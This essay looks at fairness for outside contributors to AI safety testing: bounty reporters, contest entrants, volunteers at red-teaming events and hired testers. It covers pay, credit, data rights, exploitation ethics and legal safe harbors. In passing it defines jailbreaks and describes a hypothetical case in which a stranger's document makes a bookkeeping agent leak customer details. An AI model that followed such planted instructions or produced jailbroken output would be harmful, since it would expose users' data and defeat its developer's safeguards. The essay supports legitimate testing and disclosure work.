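# Fair terms for outside contributors to AI safety testing

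## Who the outside contributors are and what happens to their findings

Outside contributors to AI safety testing look for failures in an AI system but are not on the developer's staff. Some report faults for a bounty, some enter contests, some volunteer at public events, and some do the testing as paid work. The organiser of the programme may be the developer, a platform, a non-profit or a government. It writes the terms: what a contributor may test, what a valid finding earns, whose name goes on it, who may reuse it, and who settles disputes. Contributors usually accept these terms before they know whether they will find anything.

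Companies borrowed the arrangement from computer security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces it to the mid-2000s, when web companies began to test their software less before launch and rely more on users to report bugs. By the early 2010s, Google, Facebook and others were paying for such reports. Before that, a hacker who told a company about a security flaw was more likely to be threatened than rewarded. But the paper also points out that companies paid hackers as gig workers, without job security.

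A developer's own staff cannot find every problem, because people use a general-purpose model in settings that nobody at the company thought of. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), outsiders bring knowledge of more subjects, new approaches, independence, and greater speed and volume. Automation has not removed the demand for outside help. OpenAI's engineers use its own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, but the company still raised what it pays outsiders in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security findings more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

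### Flaws and incidents

Contributors look for flaws. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. Because the policy can be implicit, a chatbot that gives a dangerous drug dose has a flaw even if its developer never wrote a rule about doses.

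An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it gives the wrong dose whenever someone asks in Polish, and an incident occurs when a patient takes that dose and falls ill. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident. The difference is mostly that safety engineers use the first word and security specialists use the second.

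The term used for a flaw can affect whether its finder is paid, because each programme accepts only certain kinds. OpenAI's policy on security vulnerabilities (2025) excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March 2026 also excludes them, though the company runs private programmes for some of the more dangerous kinds. A contributor can therefore find a genuine flaw that no open programme will pay for.

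### Four groups of contributors

Reporters in bounty programmes test on their own time, and the organiser pays them only for reports it accepts as valid. Some programmes are open to anyone who registers. Others are private. For its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI invited specialists from a vetted list, considered applications from others, and put every prompt, output, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement.

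Entrants in evaluation contests compete for a fixed pot of prizes by a deadline, so a good finding can earn nothing if others score higher. A programme called a "bounty" can also be a contest. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public AI testing, announced ten "algorithmic bias bounty" programmes, and the first was a contest with $10,000 in prizes, at all skill levels, for a statistical model that predicts whether a language model will give a factual, biased or misdirected answer to a prompt.

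In public red-teaming, volunteers at an event spend a session trying to make a model fail, as they did at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. The term comes from military and security exercises in which one team plays the adversary. Singh and colleagues held 26 interviews and observed three such events. They report that organisers usually gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. The events also teach the public how models fail. But volunteers can only judge a system that has already been built, which Singh and colleagues see as an imbalance of power.

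Testers hired by the hour or the task earn money whether or not the model fails. They include crowdworkers, who do small tasks through an online platform, and security specialists whose firm has a contract with the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from one such firm, Cathedral, would work alongside its own teams to challenge its defences.

The same person can belong to several of these groups in one year, under different terms each time. The table shows the usual pattern, but individual programmes differ from it.

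| Group | Usual pay | Credit | Secrecy | Control over data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reporters | A reward per valid report, nothing for the rest | Name or alias, often on request | Until a fix or an agreed date; stricter in private programmes | Limited by the submission licence |
| Contest entrants | Prizes for the top few | Winners' list or ranking | Often light once results are out | Set by the contest rules; winning work may become public |
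| Event volunteers | None, or a small prize | Mostly collective | Set by the event | Little; the organiser keeps the records |
| Hired testers | An hourly or per-task rate | Rare | Confidentiality clause | Little; the client usually owns the work |

### The life of a submission

Nadia is a fictional bookkeeper who sorts invoices with an AI agent, a model that carries out actions in other software for her. She suspects that a document from a stranger could make the agent leak her customers' details. The terms she encounters are real, and most of them are OpenAI's.

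OpenAI's safety bounty covers this kind of leak and runs on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounty programmes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To sign up, Nadia gives her details and agrees to both Bugcrowd's and OpenAI's rules. In exchange, she gets permission to test and usually a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires its testers to open any account with the email address they get from HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd, so that it can match test activity to reports.

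Under the scope clause, OpenAI accepts a leak of this kind only if it recurs at least 50% of the time, so once Nadia starts testing, she spends her evenings repeating the same test on dummy accounts. At this stage, nobody owes her anything for her time and skill.

Nadia's report must contain enough detail for a stranger to reproduce the problem, and Anthropic pays nothing for one that doesn't. To earn OpenAI's top safety reward, which SecurityWeek puts at $7,500, she must report a severe and consistently reproducible issue and recommend steps or mitigations. The submission licence, which sets out what the organiser and its partners may do with her material, applies from the moment she sends it.

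How much Nadia must write, and whether she can stay anonymous, depends on where she reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymity. If Nadia believes that other companies' agents share the flaw, she will probably have to tell each company herself, because recipients do not pass reports on by default.

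Staff then sort the report as valid, invalid, duplicate or out of scope. For security vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, then sends updates when it has something noteworthy to share. Its safety and security teams may also move a report from one programme to the other, which can change the reward. According to Pogorelec, base rewards for critical flaws in OpenAI's core products go up to $30,000 under the security bounty, which is four times the safety bounty's maximum.

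Nadia is also competing for the attention of the people who read reports. GitHub, which hosts software code, split its bounty into a public and a private programme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) wrote in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Anthropic kept a safety bounty invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback, as it explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Restricting access helps the people who are let in, but not a bookkeeper whom no company has heard of.

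If the report passes triage, someone has to judge how serious the flaw is. Under its terms, OpenAI decides at its own discretion whether to pay and how much. It may refuse to pay Nadia for reasons unrelated to the quality of her work, for instance because someone else reported the same flaw a day earlier. OpenAI can also use its discretion in a contributor's favour. When it raised its security rewards in November 2026, it applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days.

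Credit is easy for the organiser to give, but it comes with conditions. If the reporter of a security vulnerability asks, OpenAI includes their name or alias in any advisory it publishes. A reporter whose finding gets no advisory cannot be credited this way. OpenAI also points to a hall of fame on Bugcrowd. It generally does not assign a CVE number, the public catalogue entry for a software vulnerability, to problems on its own servers.

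OpenAI asks people who report security flaws to keep them quiet while it works on a fix. It keeps the report confidential too, except for sharing it with relevant partners, and then coordinates a disclosure timeline with the reporter. When OpenAI launched its first bounty, its security team aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). A contributor in Nadia's position has a say in the timing, but the company judges when the fix is good enough.

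An organiser may then turn the finding into training material, a public dataset or a test for later models, as far as the licence allows. Humane Intelligence took the idea for its first contest from data that the volunteers at DEF CON had produced. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

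Nadia, in turn, must stay in scope, do no harm, report honestly what she saw, and respect the agreed secrecy. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, OpenAI's 2023 rules prohibited violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data, or making the service worse for users. A tester who used threats or extortion lost the safe harbor. Secrecy is probably the only one of these duties that places a significant burden on an honest tester, since it can hold back a publication or a warning to other users.

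### Twitter's bias bounty of 2021

In an early example from September 2020, a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted on Twitter (now X) that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests that weekend. Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said in an interview for Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that companies in such cases are "essentially getting free labor". After these tests, Twitter's researchers found that the algorithm tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. The company partly withdrew it in May 2021.

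That summer Chowdhury's team asked the public to look for other problems with the model. Anyone with a HackerOne account could study it and its code from 30 July to 6 August and submit an assessment of its harms, according to the rules in Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) lists five prizes totalling $7,000: $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the first three places, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable entry. About 32 entries came in, most of them in the last hours, so roughly 27 or more won no money.

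Twitter's staff had less than 48 hours to read and grade every entry before four judges took over. Their rubric scored entries on the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of users it affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, found the criteria thoughtful overall but objected to scoring by number of users. Small groups often suffer the worst harms, and this criterion would steer entrants away from flaws that affect, for example, trans people. The worry about the rubric proved partly justified when judges and staff disagreed over the results. They created an honourable mentions category on the spot for entries with important findings but low scores.

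Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for finding that Twitter's algorithm favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs, and that in memes it favoured English text over Arabic script. Twitter credited the winners by inviting them to present their work at a DEF CON workshop and linking to the code of each winning entry, 9to5Mac reported.

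It is harder to tell how the findings changed the product, because Twitter had begun to retire the algorithm three months before the contest opened. A spokesperson later called the retirement "a work in progress". Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination* makes the sound general point that an organiser should be open about what it can change afterwards, and by when. In a later post, which Predictive Analytics World republished, Twitter concluded from the entries that "we can't solve these challenges alone". Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a standing rewards programme, although Twitter's rules had described it as a one-off.

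## Standards of fairness from citizen science and platform work

Most of the entries in Twitter's contest earned no money. Whether that was unfair depends partly on whether the entrants were volunteers on a research project or were doing piecework for a company. Volunteers would have had no claim to money, but they could expect credit and news of what came of their findings. If the work was piecework, the company should have paid for it. Citizen science has standards for the first case, and platform work, which means paid tasks that an online platform hands out and manages, has standards for the second.

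### What citizen science owes its volunteers

In citizen science, members of the public, usually unpaid, collect or analyse data for research. The European Citizen Science Association (ECSA) set out its view of good practice in *Ten Principles of Citizen Science* (2015). A working group led by the Natural History Museum in London wrote the principles with input from many ECSA members.

Several principles concern the quality of the research. A project should produce new knowledge and have a genuine scientific outcome, such as an answer to a research question. Its leaders should control for bias and evaluate both the results and the volunteers' experience. Other principles concern the volunteers, who should have a meaningful role and can choose to help frame the question, design the method and communicate the findings. Project leaders should tell volunteers how their data is used and acknowledge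 them in publications. They should also make data public, publish results in an open format where possible, and consider copyright, confidentiality, attribution and environmental impact.

None of ECSA's ten principles mentions pay. Both sides should benefit, but the benefits ECSA lists are things like publications, learning, enjoyment and a chance to influence policy. The rule on open data also has an exception for security and privacy concerns. In AI testing, this exception could leave the rule with little effect, since almost any unfixed flaw is a security concern to somebody.

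ECSA has published the principles in about 40 languages, but they include no audit, complaints procedure or penalty, so a project can cite them without anyone checking whether it follows them.

In *A framework for addressing ethical issues in citizen science*, Resnik, Elliott and Miller (2015) discuss the possible problems in more detail, sorting them into data quality, data sharing and intellectual property, conflicts of interest, and exploitation. Resnik and Miller worked at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and Elliott is a philosopher at Michigan State University.

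On data quality, they recommend training volunteers and checking their records. In 2008–2009, a North American bird survey received over 1.3 million observations, and biologists queried 378 of them. Volunteers sent 291 replies, of which 158 confirmed the original record, 45 led to a correction, and 88 gave too little evidence. Since more than half of the replies confirmed the original record, bounty staff could benefit from asking for more detail about surprising reports.

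Resnik and colleagues want scientists to explain at the start who will receive the data, when and why, and to let volunteers keep a copy. They describe how researchers at Arizona State University collected 200 blood samples from members of the Havasupai tribe in 1990. The consent form covered behavioural and mental illness, but the researchers had told tribal leaders that the study was about diabetes. The researchers later studied schizophrenia and inbreeding, and shared samples with others. In 2010 the university settled a lawsuit by apologising, returning the samples and paying $700,000. The tribe's members were research subjects, not citizen scientists, but the case is a warning to any organiser who tells testers about a narrow use of their submissions and puts a much broader licence in the terms.

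The one notable duty the framework puts on volunteers is to disclose conflicts of interest, including political and personal interests as well as financial ones. In AI testing, a volunteer might have to disclose a job with a rival developer. But Resnik and colleagues are wary of excluding people who have a stake in the result, because communities with a pollution problem often have the best reason to measure it. People harmed by a chatbot probably have the best reason to test it, too.

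The framework is advice in a journal article, and nobody enforces it as a whole.

### What platforms and their clients owe workers

Fairwork's *Principles* start from pay and working conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center set up Fairwork in 2018 as a research project. Its researchers reviewed studies of job quality, consulted platform operators, trade unions, policymakers and academics, and settled on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, so a platform can score up to ten.

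Fairwork's *Cloudwork (Online Work) Principles* (2024) set standards of fairness for tasks that people can do from anywhere. To earn the first point for pay, a platform must make sure that clients cannot avoid paying for completed work. If clients can reject work, the guideline is that they should explain why and let the worker redo it at least once. A worker who still disagrees can take the case to a neutral third party, whose decision is binding. The client may not use work that it has rejected.

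For the second point, at least 85% of the workers who earn a rate per task must make the local minimum wage after costs. Fairwork calculates the lowest fair rate per task, F, from the hourly minimum wage, M, and the average number of tasks that workers finish in an hour, A:

F = M ÷ (A ÷ 1.2)

Dividing the average number of tests completed per hour by 1.2 allows for slower, less experienced workers. With a minimum wage of $12 an hour and an average of four tests an hour, the fair rate is $3.60 per test, rather than $3 without the adjustment.

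The remaining principles cover most of what can go wrong on a platform:

- Conditions: platforms limit the oversupply of labour, warn workers about violent content before they accept a task, and penalise clients who endanger them.
- Contracts: the terms are clear, workers get notice of changes, and they keep their right to reasonable legal recourse.
- Management: workers can reach a human being, get reasons for any penalty, and appeal even after losing their account.
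- Representation: workers can organise, and they have access to independent help or an independent body in a dispute.

Fairwork also has principles for work on AI systems. The version that took effect in November 2025 (Fairwork, 2025) applied only to employment, but a newer one also covers platforms. Under the newer version, companies may not make substantial changes to terms unilaterally, and non-disclosure agreements may not stop workers from reporting safety concerns or seeking support. To earn the higher point for pay, a company must ensure that workers' earnings do not consistently fall below a living wage when the time they spend competing for work is counted, so a prize contest with a few winners would not qualify.

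Fairwork has no legal power and relies mainly on publicity. Some companies respond. Appen, which supplies data work, made 15 changes after engaging with the project, though Fairwork (2025) still gave it only 4 out of 10. Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI* is a stronger check because certificates can be suspended or revoked, but it is voluntary for firms. The scheme covers data annotation, content moderation and quality assurance. It typically leaves out research roles and specialised engineering, so it would probably cover a crowdworker who checks a chatbot's answers but not a freelance security researcher. According to HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds*, Fairwork's researchers say that voluntary measures are not enough.

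The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, wrote a shorter set of rules for people who commission "data enrichment", such as labelling and checking the data that models learn from. Its *Feedback on PAI's Guidelines and Resources* lists five: pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, provide verified instructions or training, and set up regular communication.

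In *AI is powered by data enrichment workers*, Partnership on AI recommends that a team paying per task use its pilot to measure how long the task takes, including the time spent reading instructions. The team should not simply base pay on the median time, because half the workers could then earn too little. It should pay for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud, and workers should know how to contest a rejection. By this standard, a tester who works honestly but finds nothing should still be paid.

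Google DeepMind helped to develop these guidelines and adopted them across the organisation. They grew out of Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), whose contributors included someone from OpenAI's policy staff, though the paper does not represent the views of any particular member. The Partnership encourages companies to monitor their suppliers and publish reports, and offers templates for doing so, but it cannot make them do either. Its *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* still describes the data supply chain as "largely opaque and unregulated".

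### Where the standards conflict

| Question | Citizen science | Platform work |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Optional | At least a minimum wage for completed work |
| Credit | Acknowledgement in results and publications | No rule |
| Results | Public where possible, with feedback to volunteers | Clients should tell workers what the work is for |
| Influence | A part in designing the research | Consultation and bargaining over terms |
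| Rejected contributions | Scientists may correct or discard them | Reasons, a chance to redo the work, and no use without pay |
| Disputes | No set procedure | Appeal and independent review |

A programme can do well on one side of this table and badly on the other. Someone who tests a model for a good hourly wage under a non-disclosure agreement may never learn what the developer did with the findings. A volunteer at a public event may be acknowledged in a published report but receive no money and have nobody to complain to.

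The standards also conflict on how open participation should be. Citizen science is supposed to engage the public, so it generally welcomes more volunteers. Fairwork wants platforms to manage the number of workers, because people do a lot of unpaid work when many compete for a few tasks. The online workers surveyed by Fairwork (2022) spent an average of more than 8.5 hours a week on unpaid activities, including competition entries. A bounty programme that anyone can join is therefore good practice in citizen science but a warning sign under Fairwork's standard. If organisers had to pay every participant a minimum wage, many would probably stop letting everyone join.

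Fairwork's rule against using rejected work also needs changing for AI testing. Unlike a client who can delete a rejected logo design, a developer cannot forget a reported flaw, and leaving it unfixed would harm users. A more workable rule would require developers to pay for any report they act on. Duplicate reports are harder to address because the developer may have learned nothing from the second one, even though its sender did the same work as the first sender.

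### Volunteers who test commercial products

These volunteers could be treated as citizen scientists because they often choose their own hours and may have joined to learn. Being paid would not rule this out, since Resnik and colleagues accept that citizen scientists may receive some payment.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) make the case for treating outside testers as workers. The four researchers, all at Microsoft, describe red-teaming as labour and compare it to content moderation, in which people review disturbing posts for social media companies. Developers have brought in outside experts and rewarded them with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars" (API credits are free use of the model). The more than 2,000 volunteers who tested models at DEF CON in 2023 were a more varied group than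 most company teams, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. Volunteers also get only as much psychological protection as organisers are willing to provide. The paper is an essay, not an empirical study, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) expect the hazards of red teaming to vary widely with the labour arrangement, and note that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice from researchers. Someone who signs up as a "volunteer" can therefore tell little from that word about what they will have to do.

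What the organiser does with the results seems a better guide to which standards should apply than whether the product is commercial. Citizen science offers volunteers knowledge, credit and influence instead of money. If a company keeps the findings private, names nobody and makes every decision itself, its unpaid testers receive none of these. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive, so the standards for platform work probably fit most private testing better. Citizen science standards are the better fit for an event that publishes its data, reports back to volunteers and lets them help choose what to test. An organiser can also combine the two by paying for assigned tasks and leaving open-ended exploration unpaid.

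### Exploitation by consent

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and both gain. On this view, a developer's unpaid testing day could be exploitative even if everyone went home happy. Resnik and colleagues apply his account to citizen science, arguing that volunteers may be exploited in this way if they do not get a fair share of the benefits, which can include recognition, education, ownership or money.

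The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. In one of its examples, someone sells a hiker lost in the desert a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker survives, so she is better off than she would have been with no deal. The charge of exploitation rests on her being worse off than she would have been with a fair deal.

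A fair deal is hard to define. Suppose Nadia, the bookkeeper, spends 40 hours on a finding and would not have done it for less than $800. The finding is worth $20,000 to the company, which pays her $1,000. Their combined gain is $19,200, of which Nadia gets $200. Splitting the gain equally would mean paying her $10,400.

But equal splits give odd results in other cases. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she keeps about 99.9% of the gain from buying the water, and hardly anyone would say she exploited the seller. Wertheimer instead proposed the price a hypothetical competitive market would set, with neither side taking advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If several well-informed companies could bid for Nadia's finding, they might offer $3,000, or less if plenty of other people could have found it.

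Real bounty programmes are very different from this market. A flaw in one company's model usually has one obvious buyer, which sets the price after seeing the flaw. The buyer also knows far more than the person who found the flaw about what it is worth and whether someone else has already reported it. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, outsiders could not easily tell whether the work had become more valuable or the company had been underpaying for it.

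Other philosophers would judge Nadia's case differently. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* reports that Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's market test too conservative. Sample judges a deal by whether it leaves people's basic needs unmet, so she would be more concerned about a crowdworker who needs the money for rent than about a bookkeeper with a salary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a rich person can also get an unfair price, for example when selling a yacht. Hillel Steiner considers a low price exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible.

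The main objection to all this is that contributors agreed to the terms. An essay from IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, explains the philosopher Wilkinson's view that someone who gives valid consent may be underpaid but is not exploited. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* contains a broader argument that people in many standard examples of exploitation seem to consent validly, so if valid consent makes a deal permissible, those deals are not wrong.

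How much the consent objection helps organisers depends on what contributors knew. Resnik and colleagues point out that people may volunteer hoping to shape a study, then find they are only there to collect data. Similarly, a tester who agreed to help fix one chatbot has not clearly agreed to supply training data for the next one. The objection therefore works best for a short event with plain terms, and poorly for a broad licence that few people read.

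A related puzzle is how it can be wrong for a developer to offer the public something better than nothing when it has no duty to invite them at all. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) defends the view that a job can be wrongfully exploitative even though outsiders should not prevent it. This seems right for unpaid testing. Banning the events would deprive volunteers of something they value, but critics can still fairly ask a rich company to share more of the benefit.

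The argument that contributors enjoy the work is stronger than it may look, because enjoyment is a real benefit and, in Wertheimer's competitive market, a crowd of keen amateurs would push the fair price down, perhaps to zero. But people mostly enjoy looking for flaws. Few enjoy filling in a long form, repeating a test for the twentieth time or reading abusive output, so an organiser who needs those things done has a weaker excuse for not paying.

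### Six tests for a programme's terms

Safety and the right to appeal matter in every programme, paid or unpaid. How much an organiser owes under the other headings depends on how much it controls the work and keeps the results to itself.

1. Safety: do people know about distressing material before they agree to see it, and can they stop without a penalty? A secrecy clause should never keep them from getting help.
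2. Pay: assigned work should earn at least the local minimum wage, and preferably a living wage, for all the hours it takes. If only successful reports earn money, contributors need an honest estimate of the time involved and their chances.
3. Credit: can contributors choose between their own name, an alias and anonymity? A large group should at least get a collective acknowledgement and a copy of the results.
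4. Control of data: the terms should state who will use a submission and for what, and a substantially different use should need fresh consent. A developer that acts on a report it rejected should pay for it.
5. A say in the rules: does the organiser consult contributors before it changes the terms, and do the old terms still apply to work they have already done?
6. Appeal: anyone whose report is turned down should get a reason, and someone other than the first judge should be able to overturn the decision.

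## Permission to test AI systems and to publish what is found

Outside contributors need permission to test as well as fair pay and credit, because testing an AI system can lead to a lost account or a lawyer's letter. AI companies' terms of service usually forbid deliberately making a model misbehave. The rules of a bounty or disclosure programme normally give permission to do so, and often also determine whether the tester may tell anyone else about a flaw.

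### What a tester risks

The most likely penalty is probably a banned account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people's accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had found a "visual plagiarism problem" in its images. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. In a talk of the same title, the paper's lead author added that researchers worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

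A company can also sue for breach of its terms. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues saw this as a way to deter people from checking Midjourney's images for copied work.

Computer-misuse law is more serious because it can lead to criminal charges as well as lawsuits. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It is unclear whether that includes an account holder who types an unusual prompt, but a company may have reasons to argue that it does. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into the model was hacking.

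Another US law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Wilful violations for "private financial gain" can be crimes, which might worry someone who tests for a reward and strays out of scope.

Possessing child sexual abuse material, including images generated by a model, can be a strict liability offence, which means that good intentions are no defence. Someone who checks whether an image generator refuses to produce such material may therefore commit an offence if it doesn't refuse, and may commit another by attaching the image to a report. In their later work on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, although Google sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

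A developer can promise not to ban or sue a tester, but it has no power to stop a prosecutor.

| Risk | Who can act | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned account | The developer | Leave the account open, or restore it on appeal |
| Breach of the terms of service | The developer | Waive the terms for research |
| Computer-misuse law | The developer, other affected companies, prosecutors | Authorise testing of its own systems |
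| Bypassing technical protections | Companies with a claim, prosecutors | Promise not to make a claim itself |
| Possessing illegal images | Prosecutors | Almost nothing, beyond clear guidance |

### The two safe harbors proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Inflection and Midjourney had neither a bug bounty nor a safe harbor. The existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their usage policies, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

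The paper's account of how this affected research is less solid, because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They described people who chose tamer subjects to avoid trouble, or who showed their results only to close contacts. They also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes. The authors admit that these conversations left out anyone the risks had already put off, so they could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

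The paper proposed two voluntary promises. Under one, the legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research within its disclosure rules. It would make no DMCA claim, treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith. The developer would not be the only judge of good faith.

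The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would not restrict research just because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeal for suspended users, and reinstatement if the suspension was a mistake.

Testers would keep the usual duties of a bounty programme. A tester who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

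One objection to safe harbors is that attackers would call themselves researchers. This is a weak objection to the legal safe harbor, because a court can look at what the person actually did, and someone who broke the rules would get no protection. It is a stronger objection to the technical safe harbor, because a developer has to decide whether to block an account while the dangerous output is still appearing, and a later review cannot take that output back.

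Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would give access to its own people and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. This would reduce favouritism by developers but do little for Nadia, the bookkeeper, who has no university to vouch for her. Being able to appeal a ban matters more for people like her.

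### What developers allow now

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. Progress elsewhere was slow, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that developers' policies often discouraged outside evaluation.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that build AI products and found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of them. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of these, 67% had a safe-harbor clause, compared with 18% of the companies whose policies covered only traditional flaws. In total, about 54 companies, or a fifth of the sample, had such a clause.

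Even these clauses protect only the research that a programme accepts, and many programmes exclude the flaws that safety testers care about most. Jailbreaks were in scope in three of the policies' 11 mentions of them, and hallucinations, where a model makes things up, were in scope in one of seven. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions. Google said it left out jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent fully.

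A company may have a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it is a poor reason to withhold permission to test. The company could refuse to pay for a kind of flaw and still promise not to ban the people who look for it. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies, including OpenAI at the time, came close to this by offering a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI problems. Such a channel provides a safe harbor only if the company extends the promise to people who use it.

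Rules written for software can also fit models badly. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, researchers should take only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One demonstration may be enough for a software bug, but showing that a model fails one time in five takes many trials, and a cautious tester could reasonably wonder how many the policy allows.

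### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It had offered a similar promise for ordinary security research since 2022. HackerOne sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in making testers feel safe.

The new version covers work that the older one might have missed, such as probing how a model behaves, looking for unintended outputs, and testing whether its safety measures hold. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it, and grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. These commitments provide most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues asked for.

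The company must also support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. HackerOne's announcement does not define "support". The equivalent promise in the 2024 proposal was only to make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith, which would help in court but would not pay for a lawyer.

HackerOne advises that neither the researcher nor the company should decide alone what counts as good faith. If they disagree, they should look to common best practices and standards. It also advises that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively or make it depend on whether the researcher accepted certain terms when submitting the report. This is a clear improvement on "final and sole discretion", but HackerOne names no arbitrator for cases where the two sides still disagree after consulting best practices.

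No company has to adopt these protections. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but a customer must choose the AI version. A company that does so gets a badge on its programme page and can turn the protection off only through HackerOne's staff. Testers should therefore look for the AI badge, because a company can have the older safe harbor without the AI version.

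The gaps are fairly large:

- Adopting the safe harbor does not change a programme's scope. A company can display the badge and still keep its most popular chatbot off the list of systems that people may test.
- It applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a shop's chatbot runs on another developer's model, the shop cannot give permission on that developer's behalf.
- The commitments in HackerOne's announcement do not include keeping accounts open. An exemption from the terms of service may remove the usual reason for a ban, but it is weaker than an explicit promise with an appeal.
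- A company cannot promise that prosecutors will stay away, least of all where illegal images are involved.

### Prosecutors and copyright officials

In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As Longpre and colleagues quote it, the policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", provided they try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

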